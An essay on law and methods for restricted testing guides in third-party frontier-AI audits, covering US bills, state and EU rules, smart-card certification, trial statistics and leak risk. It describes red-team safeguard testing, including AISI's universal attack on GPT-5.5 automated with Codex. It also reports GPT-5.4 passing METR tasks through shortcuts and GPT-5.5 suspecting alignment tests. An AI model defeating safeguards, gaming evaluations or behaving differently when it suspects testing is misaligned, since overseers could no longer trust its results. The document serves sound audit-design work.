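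The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would create a federal system of AI audits. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By mid-November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the bill's audit mandate in September, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

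The July text is unlikely to become law unchanged. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte. She published an outline of her changes on November 19 but had not released the full text by November 29 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session opens in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership that month, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

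The July version has two kinds of audit. Under section 4, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would hire a third party every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. The auditor would follow "generally accepted" approaches and methods. Under section 5, companies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), an auditor licensed by the government.

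An IVO would have to decide whether the company's safeguards are adequate, which is a harder question than the section 4 auditor faces. The bill defines adequacy by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. That definition leaves a great deal to judgment, and an auditor would most want guidance on those judgments.

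#### What would have to go through public rulemaking

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and give the new official 180 days to issue regulations for IVOs. Under section 3(c)(3), these would include "minimum requirements for assessments". Section 3(a) requires every regulation to go through the public procedure in section 553. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls this a narrow rulemaking authority. The bill doesn't expressly provide for guidance on testing, but agencies generally don't need special permission to give advice.

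A requirement that every IVO test a model with its safeguards removed would therefore belong in a public regulation, while a description of three promising ways to get past a particular refusal could go in a restricted guide. The IVO's lead partner would have to certify that the assessment complied with the regulations, but not that it followed the guidance.

The Under Secretary might want a compromise, such as a public regulation that requires IVOs to consult the current guide and explain any departure from it. That is probably lawful if every IVO has the guide. The risk is that all the substance would be in a document that nobody could comment on. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington sent pollution limits for cement plants back to the EPA, in part because the agency had not given the industry timely access to the test results and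 procedures behind them. A public pass mark that makes sense only with a secret scoring method would invite the same complaint.

#### Which records would be exempt

Section 5(r) exempts from FOIA "assessment reports, summaries, and supporting materials disclosed to the Under Secretary" under section 5. This covers what auditors and developers submit, but would not cover advice the Under Secretary gives them.

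| Record | Within section 5(r)? |
|---|---|
| An IVO's assessment report, given to the Under Secretary | Yes |
| The IVO's working papers, given to the Under Secretary | Yes, as supporting materials |
| The same papers, given to the Attorney General | Not on the wording, which names only the Under Secretary |
| An unredacted section 4 compliance audit | No, because the exemption is limited to section 5 |
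| An applicant's plan setting out its test methods | Probably not, since section 3 governs the plan |
| A testing guide that the Under Secretary writes | No |

Under this wording, if an IVO copied pages of the guide into its working papers and gave them to the Under Secretary, that copy would arguably be exempt, while the original in the Under Secretary's own files would not. Some of the other gaps matter less because Exemption 4 would often protect a company's confidential business information anyway, but it would not protect a guide that officials had written.

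Section 5(r) also cites section 552 as a whole, without the paragraph number that the 2009 amendment calls for. A court might excuse the omission because the intention is plain and one Congress cannot bind the next. It would be safer to add the number while Trahan is rewriting the bill, and also to name testing guidance if Congress wants to protect it.

#### How advice would affect an auditor's liability

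Section 5(q) would give advice only limited legal weight. An IVO licensed at the time of its assessment would be immune from suits over losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, whether or not it had followed guidance. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

Guidance matters to that exception because an IVO could not be guilty of wilful misconduct, as a matter of law, if it had met its obligations under section 5 and followed all applicable "regulations, guidelines, or recommendations" from the Under Secretary. The definition of wilful misconduct comes from the PREP Act, a 2005 statute that shields people who make or administer vaccines and other emergency treatments. Under that definition, a person must have acted for a wrongful purpose, knowingly without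 justification, and in disregard of an obvious and very serious risk. An IVO that ignored the guide for sensible technical reasons would fall far short of that definition, so it would remain legally free to depart from the advice.

In practice the provision would still push auditors towards compliance. A firm's lawyers would prefer a complete defence to a strong one, and an insurer might make the firm follow the guide as a condition of cover. This is a problem if the guide is out of date, because an IVO that knew of a better attack might run only the recommended one. A reasonable way to reduce this danger is for the guide to recommend departures whenever an auditor has grounds to think another method would reveal more.

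Confidentiality makes the defence harder to justify. The family of someone killed in an attack could lose their case because the IVO had followed a document the family was never allowed to read. The bill also postpones discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, until the IVO has had a chance to seek dismissal and the court has ruled. A judge could let the family's lawyers read the guide under a protective order, and any law that bases a defence on restricted guidance should provide for that.

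The defence might also turn the guide into a rule. In *General Electric v. EPA*, the agency's commitment to accept a particular figure counted towards treating its document as a rule. Here Congress would attach the legal benefit, and an IVO could decline it and use another method. A court would probably still treat the guide as advice, provided that the Under Secretary didn't write it as commands.

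#### What happens when the government acts on a finding

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary "has published methods" relevant to the decision, a technical assessment using those methods must come before the formal finding. This duty would not apply to a Secretary who had published no such methods, so the clause creates a slight incentive to keep methods secret, which the drafters can't have intended.

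The developer would have better protection at a hearing. It could apply for one within ten days of receiving a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to hand over all the information the order was based on and show that adequate evidence supported it. If that information included a restricted guide, the developer would see the relevant part. Anyone writing a guide should therefore assume that any attack method in it may be disclosed to the company it was used against.

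### Illinois and California

Illinois will require audits before the federal government does, unless Congress moves quickly. SB 315 passed the state House 110 to 0 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its annual third-party audits start in 2028, and auditors must follow generally accepted standards, but hardly any exist yet for frontier AI. A confidential guide could not easily become one, because a standard gains acceptance after many people have read and debated it.

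SB 315 has the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security issue guidance in consultation with the state's attorney general. It also exempts specified information from the Illinois public-records law. LegiScan's summary lists the guidance and the exemption separately and doesn't mention confidential instructions to auditors. The state's general administrative law would limit the legal force of any such instructions. It defines a rule broadly enough to include many general interpretations of law, and a rule has no effect against anyone until the agency has filed it and made it available for public inspection.

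California's SB 813 and AB 1405 deal more with who may audit AI than with how audits are done. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself in some injury lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 set up state enrolment for AI auditors. Neither version provided for confidential testing guidance.

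California is also the hardest place to give a private guide any official weight. Its law forbids agencies to use "underground regulations", which are guidelines, manuals or instructions of general application that interpret or implement a law without having gone through formal rulemaking. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the state's Supreme Court held that a wage policy in an enforcement manual was void for this reason. An agency that gave every approved auditor the same confidential instructions would run a serious risk of breaking this rule, even if it called them optional.

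Federal law could displace some of this. The July text of the FRONTIER Act bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in third-party auditing, and Rep. Trahan's office listed the Illinois law among the act's targets. Trahan's November outline would instead keep state laws that protect the public more than federal law does. Purely advisory guidance for auditors might survive under either version, since it places no obligation on developers.

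### The European Union

The EU's AI Act combines binding duties with a voluntary code that has legal consequences. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier models, must evaluate those models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's AI Office may also evaluate a model, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so. Officials and experts must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain.

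Most of the detail on outside evaluators is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties in some other adequate way.

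Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice suggest what would happen to a secret equivalent. In 2005, security staff at Vienna airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The list of banned articles was in an unpublished annex to an EU regulation, and the Court ruled in 2009 that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals. The outcome was almost the reverse of that in Gilmore's case in the United States, which also challenged secret airport rules.

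The second judgment, from 2024, concerned technical standards for toy safety. Following such a standard is optional, but if a manufacturer follows it, its product is presumed lawful. The Court held that the standards were part of EU law because of this legal effect, and that the public interest in reading them overrode the commercial interest in keeping them behind a paywall. A restricted AI testing guide that carried a similar presumption would be vulnerable to the same argument. If the guide carried no legal benefit, the Commission could defend the restriction more easily, since EU rules on access to documents contain exceptions that protect public security and the purpose of inspections and audits.

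### Executive Order 14409

The White House's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models avoids most of these problems because it is voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported that the order behind it, which President Trump signed on June 2, expressly denies any authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Because the framework imposes no new duty on anyone, the government did not have to propose it publicly as a rule.

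That defence depends on companies being free to say no. De Mooy doubts that they are, and suggests that developers cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. While officials were preparing the framework, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through a restricted two-week rollout. The export order gives developers reason to think hard before declining a voluntary review, but it came from a separate legal power, so it doesn't show that the framework itself is binding.

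De Mooy's other complaints are about procedure. She finds that the GPT-5.6 episode left it unclear when the 30-day review period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when time runs out. Developers also have no defined way to appeal. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. De Mooy would keep specific technical findings classified but publish the existence, length and outcome of each review.

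The government's strongest reason for secrecy applies to the tests, because a hostile state could use a list of the hacking tasks that worry American agencies. US rules allow classification only to protect national security, and the cyber benchmarks plausibly qualify. But the framework as a whole is not classified, so this reason cannot explain why the administration has withheld the entire text.

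The National Security Agency (NSA) leads the group that developed the framework, so the government can withhold it more easily than it could a Commerce Department guide. A 1959 statute lets the NSA withhold almost any information about its activities, and courts accept that statute as a basis for withholding under Exemption 3. The government could get the same protection for an auditors' guide by routing it through the NSA, but it would then be asking private auditors to rely on an intelligence agency that is free to tell them very little.

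The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10 by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would remove the voluntary element. It would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release and, generally, to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. Gottheimer believes outside testers are helpful but lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports. Under the bill, a company might have to change a model because of a classified test that it could not examine. The bill would allow release if the government missed its deadline, but this would not help a developer who received the recommendations on time and thought the test was wrong.

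## Writing the guide

Security certification for smart cards is the closest working model for a restricted testing guide. Bank cards and passports contain chips that hold secret keys, and in Europe approved laboratories try to break into a chip before a certification body vouches for it. The certification scheme publishes its scoring rules but not the detailed attack methods.

### Two documents for smart cards

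The public document is *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It supports a certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. It describes each type of attack only in outline. For example, it explains that a well-timed burst of light can make a chip skip an instruction, but not how to aim the light at a particular product. ENISA refers readers to the certification bodies for the details and for more scored examples.

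JHAS, a working group of European certifiers, develops the scoring rules with the industry. Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013), an earlier version, credits national security agencies such as France's ANSSI, along with chip makers, card vendors and laboratories, with helping to compile the attack examples. A group of national authorities endorses each new version, and the European Commission makes it binding by adding it to a regulation. The process is slow, since ENISA dates its first version to October 2022 and the Commission adopted the text only in January 2024.

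JHAS also maintains the restricted collection of attack methods. The group based its scored examples on theoretical chip designs to protect manufacturers, according to *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards*, which Schröder presented on its behalf. An AI guide could likewise use an invented model in its worked examples.

Some chip certifiers do not keep their testing guidance secret. PSA Certified's scheme for chips in internet-connected devices publishes the attacks in scope (*Attack Methods*, 2022) and gives laboratories a fixed time for testing. A fixed time makes the cost predictable, but manufacturers then know when the attacks will stop.

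### Scoring an attack on a chip

The European score rises with the difficulty of the attack and has two parts. *Identification* means finding an attack and showing that it succeeds. *Exploitation* means repeating it on another chip, and the scheme assumes that a different person does this from a step-by-step script. Evaluators award points in each part for time, expertise, knowledge of the chip, access to samples, and equipment. They add points if the attacker needed special test samples.

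One of ENISA's examples is a laser attack that bypasses a chip's authentication. The chip has no protective packaging.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 2 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Fewer than 10 samples: 0 | Fewer than 10 samples: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
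| Special test samples | Not required: 0 | Not applicable |
| **Subtotal** | **8** | **10** |

The total is 18. A score of 16 to 20 means the chip resists only attackers with "Basic" potential. The next bands are Enhanced-Basic (21 to 24), Moderate (25 to 30) and High (31 and above). At the most demanding level of evaluation, a chip has to resist attackers with High potential, so this attack alone would fail it. If the manufacturer glues the chip to a second chip that it needs to work, the same attack scores 24, because the attacker will probably destroy several samples while separating them.

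The rules for scoring are at least as useful to an AI guide as the points themselves. ENISA expects testing of a new chip at the top level to take about three person-months, but a laboratory may use a different figure if it explains why to the certification body. An AI guide needs a similar advisory minimum. Certification bodies also set a date after which the work of inventing an attack no longer earns points, because later attackers can start from what is already known. The developer can challenge a score, and the certification body settles any disagreement that remains.

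### What does not carry over to AI models

The points themselves would be nearly useless for AI because they can't distinguish a good safeguard from a poor one. Suppose specialists from several fields spend two months finding a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, using ordinary computers and public information. Anyone can then repeat the attack within an hour by pasting the prompt into a chat window. On ENISA's scale, finding the attack scores 13 (5 for time, 7 for expertise and 1 for equipment), and repeating it scores 2 (for equipment). The total of 15 is too low for even a Basic rating, although the attack took experts two months to find.

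The distinction between finding an attack and repeating it is still worth keeping, because the difference in effort is often larger for AI. An attacker can repeat a prompt attack just by copying the text, whereas repeating a laser attack requires a laser.

Chips also stay the same after sale, whereas a developer can change a hosted AI model or its filters overnight. The same prompt can fail once and succeed on the next attempt, so AI testers need many trials where a chip laboratory might need one convincing demonstration. Europe's chip certifiers also had government-backed bodies to settle disagreements about scores, but no one does this for AI audits yet.

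### What public AI guidance leaves open

AI auditors already have a fair amount of public advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published instructions for third-party evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The instructions build on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks from the US standards institute that houses CAISI. They also refer readers to CAISI's work on models that cheat in tests and its work with the UK's AISI on analysing test logs.

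OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) discusses how to match a test to the claim it is meant to support. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the access and expertise that different kinds of assessment need.

| Guidance | What it gives an auditor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 and the related CAISI work | Practices for automated benchmarks and for checking test records | How to try to defeat safeguards |
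| International Network | Steps for choosing, running and debugging automated tests | Safeguard testing, the interpretation of results, and what to cut when money is short |
| OpenAI's playbook | Advice on tools, budgets and checks for misleading results | A minimum number of trials, and tests for misalignment |
| Frontier Model Forum | Access and expertise for each type of assessment | Minimum effort, when to stop, and when the advice expires |
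| AEF-1 (AI Evaluator Forum) | Minimum operating conditions, including time | The technique for a particular test |

The advice is least detailed on safeguard testing, which is also where publishing details would help attackers most. These documents explain how to split a data set and label a log file, but not how much attacking a safeguard should withstand to be considered adequate.

OpenAI already fills part of the gap by privately sharing "specific maximum-elicitation guidance" with evaluators, which the playbook does not reproduce. This may be the closest thing to a restricted, advisory guide for outside testers, but it was written by the company whose models are being tested. A developer knows better than anyone which settings suit its model, so auditors should use the advice, but they should also try approaches the developer didn't suggest.

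### Stating the claim, the attacker and the access

A guide should begin with the claim being tested, because different claims need different tests. OpenAI's playbook separates claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it compares with other models. A comparison needs the same tools and budget for every model, while a capability test needs whatever tools bring out the model's best performance, even if no other model gets them.

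The running example, that safeguards keep a novice from getting serious help with a biological weapon, is too vague to test. A testable version would name the model and the safeguards, describe the novice's training, limit the time and money available, and define "serious help". It would also list what the claim does not cover, such as help for trained biologists. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators settle and approve their plan before they start working with the model. The public companion should contain the whole claim.

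The threat model comes next and describes who is attacking and with what resources. OpenAI warns that a test with too small a budget can miss attacks that a real adversary could carry out, while one with too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or severe than it is.

To test a claim about novices, the guide should ask experts to look for attacks and then check whether novices can use them. Hiring only novices as attackers would be a mistake, because a novice may be using an expert's work. The smart-card scheme scores attacks on the assumption that one person finds the attack and another follows the script. Expert testers at the UK's AISI, for example, found an attack on GPT-5.5 that worked across all the malicious cybersecurity queries OpenAI had provided. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a tool that applied the attack automatically. An outsider with that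 tool would need much less skill than the people who built it.

The companion can describe the attacker's skill, time and budget in general terms.

The access testers need also depends on the claim. The biological claim should be tested both with and without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum adds that testers benefit from a clear statement of what the model may and may not answer, and from a list of known vulnerabilities so they don't waste time rediscovering them.

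Privileged access makes attacks easier to find, so the score has to allow for it. Chip laboratories have the same problem with "open samples", chips that let evaluators switch off some protections. ENISA asks them to score the attack twice. One score estimates the effort an attacker would need without such a chip. The other uses the laboratory's actual effort plus points for the difficulty of obtaining the chip. The lower score normally counts, because an attacker would take the easier route. However, evaluators disregard the route that depends on the open sample if the attack is impractical without it, the sample is not publicly available, and users can't reach the same function on an ordinary chip.

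An auditor who has read a safeguard's source code could give two estimates of the effort needed to defeat it. One would cover an outsider working through the chat window, and the other would include the effort of stealing the code or persuading an employee to leak it. The guide's companion document should list the minimum access auditors need, so that readers can tell when a developer has refused some of it.

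### Choosing tests and setting a minimum effort

The guide then names the families of test. For the biological claim, there might be four:

- **Capability tests without safeguards** show whether the model has dangerous knowledge to protect.
- **Expert probing** has specialists work through realistic scenarios with the model and judge the help it gives.
- **Automated safeguard tests** send large numbers of harmful requests and count the failures.
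- **Adversarial testing** has people try to defeat the safeguards and adapt their approach as they learn.

OpenAI used expert probing for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Specialists brought their own biological scenarios to a version of the model that would answer any request, then scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. This is more realistic than a multiple-choice test, but the specialists still have to imagine what a novice would do with the answers.

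The companion can name all four families and explain what each contributes, much as ENISA does for chip attacks. The restricted guide would contain the attack methods and the reasons for trying some before others.

The guide should then set a minimum elicitation effort that covers the attackers' skills, tools, number of attempts and computing budget, as well as their hours. Hours alone are a poor measure because an experienced attacker with good software can do more in a day than a beginner can in a month. OpenAI reports that in one AISI test of hacking ability, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even that result was only a lower bound on the model's ability.

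A guide can turn that finding into a check in which testers reach the minimum, then double the budget on part of the test. If the result hardly changes, they have some evidence that the minimum was enough. If it changes a lot, they continue or report that they have not found the limit.

Testers also need to separate the items they use to develop a method from those they use to report results. The International Network recommends trying out ideas on two to five items, refining prompts on 70 to 80 per cent of the set, and reserving the other 20 to 30 per cent for the reported result. It calls mixing these groups one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The advice concerns capability tests, but it suits safeguard tests too. Attackers can develop a method on one group of harmful requests and then measure its success on requests they have not used. Otherwise the result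 may only show that the method works on the requests used to develop it.

The companion should publish this minimum, which auditors remain free to exceed.

### Scoring the results

A scoring rule for safeguards has to cover how to grade each answer and then how to rate the attack that produced it. To grade answers to the biological requests, assessors need descriptions of what counts as no help, minor help and serious help. If another AI model does the grading, the International Network wants people to check a representative sample of its decisions. Graders should also distinguish a refusal from an incompetent answer, since only the refusal is evidence that a safeguard worked.

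A model deserves no credit for passing a task by exploiting a shortcut. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks this way, and without those passes the estimate fell to about 6 hours, OpenAI reports. A scoring rule that doesn't cover shortcuts can therefore change a headline result by a factor of two.

Auditors should also record signs that the model recognised the test. When Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, the model answered correctly. But in 52 per cent of the samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. The result is reassuring, but less so than if the model had suspected nothing.

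The guide could rate the attack using the two parts of the smart-card score, the effort to find an attack and the effort to repeat it, and report each in ordinary units. For example, an attack might take an expert 80 hours to find and a novice ten minutes to repeat. Adding these into one number would hide the most worrying fact, that a novice can repeat the attack so quickly. Once somebody publishes the method, the time needed to find it drops to almost zero, and the auditor should revise the rating.

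The guide should also have auditors report the cost of each success. If an attempt costs $2 and works 1 per cent of the time, a success costs $200 on average, so even a method that rarely works may be cheap to use. The companion can publish the grading categories, the units and invented examples.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose testers send 300 harmful requests and the safeguards block every one. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability *p* of failure, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)^300. This equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 0.0099. The testers can therefore put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate, because a higher rate would produce a clean run less than one time in 20.

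Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives a quick approximation of the bound. To bring it down to 0.1 per cent, testers need about 3,000 clean trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, and testers would then need 473 trials in total, with no further failures, to get back to 1 per cent.

If a safeguard fails 1 per cent of the time, someone who can make 300 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. For a safeguard against biological weapons, one success could be all an attacker needs. The guide should therefore state how many attempts a real attacker could make before the developer noticed and closed the account.

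The calculation also depends on what counts as a trial. If testers run 30 different prompts ten times each, they have 300 results, but the ten results for each prompt may be nearly identical. If the model responds the same way every time it gets a given prompt, the testers have only 30 independent trials and the upper bound rises to 9.5 per cent.

The formula assumes independent requests drawn at random from a fixed population, all with the same chance of success. An adaptive attacker violates the independence assumption by reading each refusal, changing the next prompt, and keeping whatever seems to help. The 200th attempt may therefore be much more likely to succeed than the first. Once a prompt works, the attacker can reuse it, and the model may fail on it close to 100 per cent of the time. The 300 clean trials may accurately describe how the model handles ordinary harmful requests but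 provide very little evidence about what a determined person can do.

One remedy is to count whole campaigns instead of prompts. If ten teams each spend 100 hours attacking and all ten fail, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 26 per cent on the share of comparable teams that would succeed. That bound is weak for a thousand hours of work, and it may also be too low, because teams that follow the same guide are likely to try similar things and miss similar weaknesses. Auditors can't realistically hire 300 expert teams to bring it down to 1 per cent. For adversarial testing, they should report who attacked, for how long and with what tools, rather than convert the result into a failure rate.

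The stopping rule needs to be set before testing begins, or testers can stop whenever the results look good. Suppose a safeguard fails 1 per cent of the time. A batch of 300 trials has about a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures. If the developer makes ineffective repairs and asks for a new batch each time, the chance that at least one of ten batches shows no failures rises to about 40 per cent. An auditor who reports only that batch badly misleads the reader, even though every trial in it was genuine.

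Automated tests can stop after a fixed number of trials. For adversarial testing, a sensible rule is to finish the minimum effort and then continue for as long as the attackers are making progress. If the deadline comes first, the auditor should report the result as a lower bound on the risk. Testers should continue after a successful attack to find out whether it works on other requests, but they must stop immediately if the model begins to affect real people or systems. All of this can be published in the companion, including the number of trials and the definition of a trial, since an attacker gains little from knowing it.

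### Departures and expiry

Auditors will sometimes have good reasons to depart from the guide. A recommended test may not suit a model's design, or an auditor may know of a stronger attack. For each departure, the auditor should record the original advice, the replacement, the reason, and the likely effect on the result. Someone outside the audit team should read this record. Chip laboratories send their reasons to the certification body, but an AI audit may have no equivalent, so the guide has to name a reader.

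Departures that make a test easier to pass deserve more suspicion than those that make it harder. An auditor who cuts the attack time from 200 hours to 120 because the developer set a short deadline has reason to narrow the conclusion. An auditor who replaces an old attack with a better one needs to add only a short note. The companion should explain this difference and identify any parts of the test that the public criteria require, because auditors can't depart from those on their own authority.

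The last item to draft is an expiry date for each part of the guide. ENISA reviews its list of chip attacks "as necessary", which may be enough for hardware that takes years to design, but AI guidance needs specific dates. The claim and grading categories could last a year. Attack methods might need review every three months, or sooner if a developer releases a model with new tools or someone publishes a new type of attack. These intervals are guesses, and the authors should shorten them if auditors keep finding the advice out of date.

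After a guide expires, auditors should be able to use it only if they explain why it still applies. Otherwise a guide that its team has stopped updating could stay in use by default. The companion should show the guide's version number, issue date and expiry date, so that readers of an audit report know how old the advice was.

### Reviewing and testing a draft

Outsiders should review the draft before auditors rely on it, but they can't publish what they read. This makes the job unattractive to academics, whose careers depend on publishing, and deprives everyone else of their criticism. Paying reviewers partly solves the first problem. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors and never makes it depend on the results. Its contract excerpts also include a confidentiality term that ends after two years, except for trade secrets. Confidentiality for a guide's reviewers could end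 after a similar period, except for attack methods that still work.

The panel should include people who can find different kinds of mistakes. A biologist can judge whether the scenarios are realistic, a statistician can check what counts as an independent trial, and an experienced attacker can spot obvious omissions. At least one member should have no financial ties to a developer. JHAS collaborates with manufacturers, which gives it knowledge that outsiders lack but also gives companies a say in the tests their own products must pass.

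People who write a restricted guide could record how they responded to each reviewer recommendation, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and publish a short version with the reviewers' names, the number of recommendations and the number declined. Each reviewer should also have the right to publish a brief verdict that reveals no technique. A verdict such as "I would not rely on the section about automated tests" gives readers a warning they need without helping attackers.

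Reviewers can find flaws in the reasoning, but only people who use the guide will discover that an instruction is ambiguous. Two teams should therefore try the draft on the same fixed version of a model without talking to each other. If one team concludes that the safeguards hold and the other defeats them in an afternoon, the writers need to find out whether the guide was unclear or one team was better. It would also help to have a third team work without the guide, because if that team does just as well, the guide may not be worth the effort of keeping it secret.

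The two teams should also grade the same set of answers, which tests the scoring rule separately from their skill at attacking. A high rate of agreement can be misleading, because two teams that each rate 90 per cent of answers harmless will agree on 82 per cent by chance alone. The guide's writers should look closely at the answers that at least one team considered dangerous, because the audit's result depends on them.

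### Keeping the guide from becoming a checklist

A guide can make audits worse, even if auditors like it, because they may follow its list instead of inventing attacks. Following the list is quicker and easier to defend if something goes wrong, particularly if the law rewards auditors for following official recommendations. Developers also learn from each audit what testers tend to try. After a few rounds, a model may resist every attack in the guide but still fail against attacks it doesn't cover.

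Chip certifiers have tried to prevent this. ENISA requires laboratories to consider, but not necessarily carry out, every attack on its public list, and encourages them to look for new ones. Schröder notes that evaluators may use the group's scored examples but must still run penetration tests (real attempts to break in) wherever they can't fully assess an attack on paper.

An AI guide could go further and reserve part of the minimum effort, perhaps a third, for attacks that it doesn't mention. Auditors would record whether they found each weakness through the guide or through their own search. If most of the serious ones came from their own search, the guide's authors should revise it before its expiry date. If none did, the guide may be very good, or the auditors may have spent the reserved time on variations of its advice. A reviewer should be able to tell which by reading the testing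 logs for a few hours.

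## Controlling access to the guide

A restricted guide has to stay secret from outsiders who could misuse it, from the developer under test, and from the model. Most security controls are designed to stop outsiders and do little to prevent a developer from reading each test on its own servers while the auditor runs it.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), is the most detailed public study of secure access. The study, which Google supported, drew on three workshops and contact with 39 experts. It describes what could go wrong when outsiders get access to a closed model, rates how much each type of access contributes to each danger, and proposes controls.

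They call the ratings indicative. Most of the dangers involve stealing or tampering with a model. The closest thing to a testing guide in their matrix is "evaluation data and results". They rate its overall risk among the lowest but its danger of accidental exposure as high. If they are right, a guide's owner should worry about shared folders and misdirected emails at least as much as about spies. One of their examples is Meta's LLaMA model, which appeared in full on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, after Meta gave it to approved researchers in 2023. They class this as accidental, although somebody must have chosen to upload the model.

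Nearly all the controls in the RUSI study protect the developer from the evaluator. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting both, because evaluators also have secrets, such as unpublished test sets. It argues that current arrangements are particularly poor at keeping those secrets from developers.

### Vetting and need-to-know tiers

The guide's owner first has to decide who may read it. Vetting can cover a person's identity, employer and financial ties, and the security of the employer's computers. It keeps out impostors and careless firms, but it takes time, and auditors rarely have much. SecureBio had four days to test Astra, too few for a background check. The owner therefore needs a standing list of approved readers before any audit begins.

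OpenAI already vets security researchers who want less restricted versions of its models through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. But a developer should not decide who can read a guide for testing developers, because it could exclude the auditors it liked least. Vetting also reveals little about what a person will do two years later if they are passed over for promotion or offered a better job.

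Need-to-know tiers limit the damage that any one reader can do. The guide for the biological-misuse test might have three.

| Tier | Contents | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| General | Detailed threat model, advice on which tests to try first | All approved auditors |
| Methods | Attack methods for one subject, such as biology | Testers working on that subject |
| Items | Live test items and their replacements | The few people who run or maintain the test |

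The main drawback of tiered access is that testers see less of each other's work. A trick the cybersecurity team discovered may also get past the biological safeguards, but the biology team won't know to try it unless someone can tell them about it. At least one person therefore has to read all the tiers, and that person could do the most harm by leaking.

### A simple leak model

Suppose each reader independently has a probability *p* of leaking the guide in a given year. With *n* readers, the guide stays secret for the year with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance of it staying secret is about 82 per cent with 20 readers, about 50 per cent with 69, and about 13 per cent with 200.

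| Readers | 0.1% yearly chance each | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 95% | 77% |
| 20 | 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 200 | 82% | 13% | Under 0.01% |

The 1 per cent rate is an illustration, and the table shows how much the results change with it. Making readers ten times more reliable has about the same effect as having a tenth as many of them. The number of readers can also grow quickly. If the six companies in the White House accord each hired an auditor, and each auditor gave the guide to ten people, it would have 60 readers and, at the 1 per cent rate, about a 55 per cent chance of staying confidential for the year.

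If 200 people need to read a passage in the general tier, the guide's writers should expect it to leak and leave out anything that would seriously help an attacker. There is then little reason to restrict the passage, so most of the general tier probably belongs in the public companion. Secrecy makes more sense for attack methods that 20 people read, and the most sense for test items that only five read.

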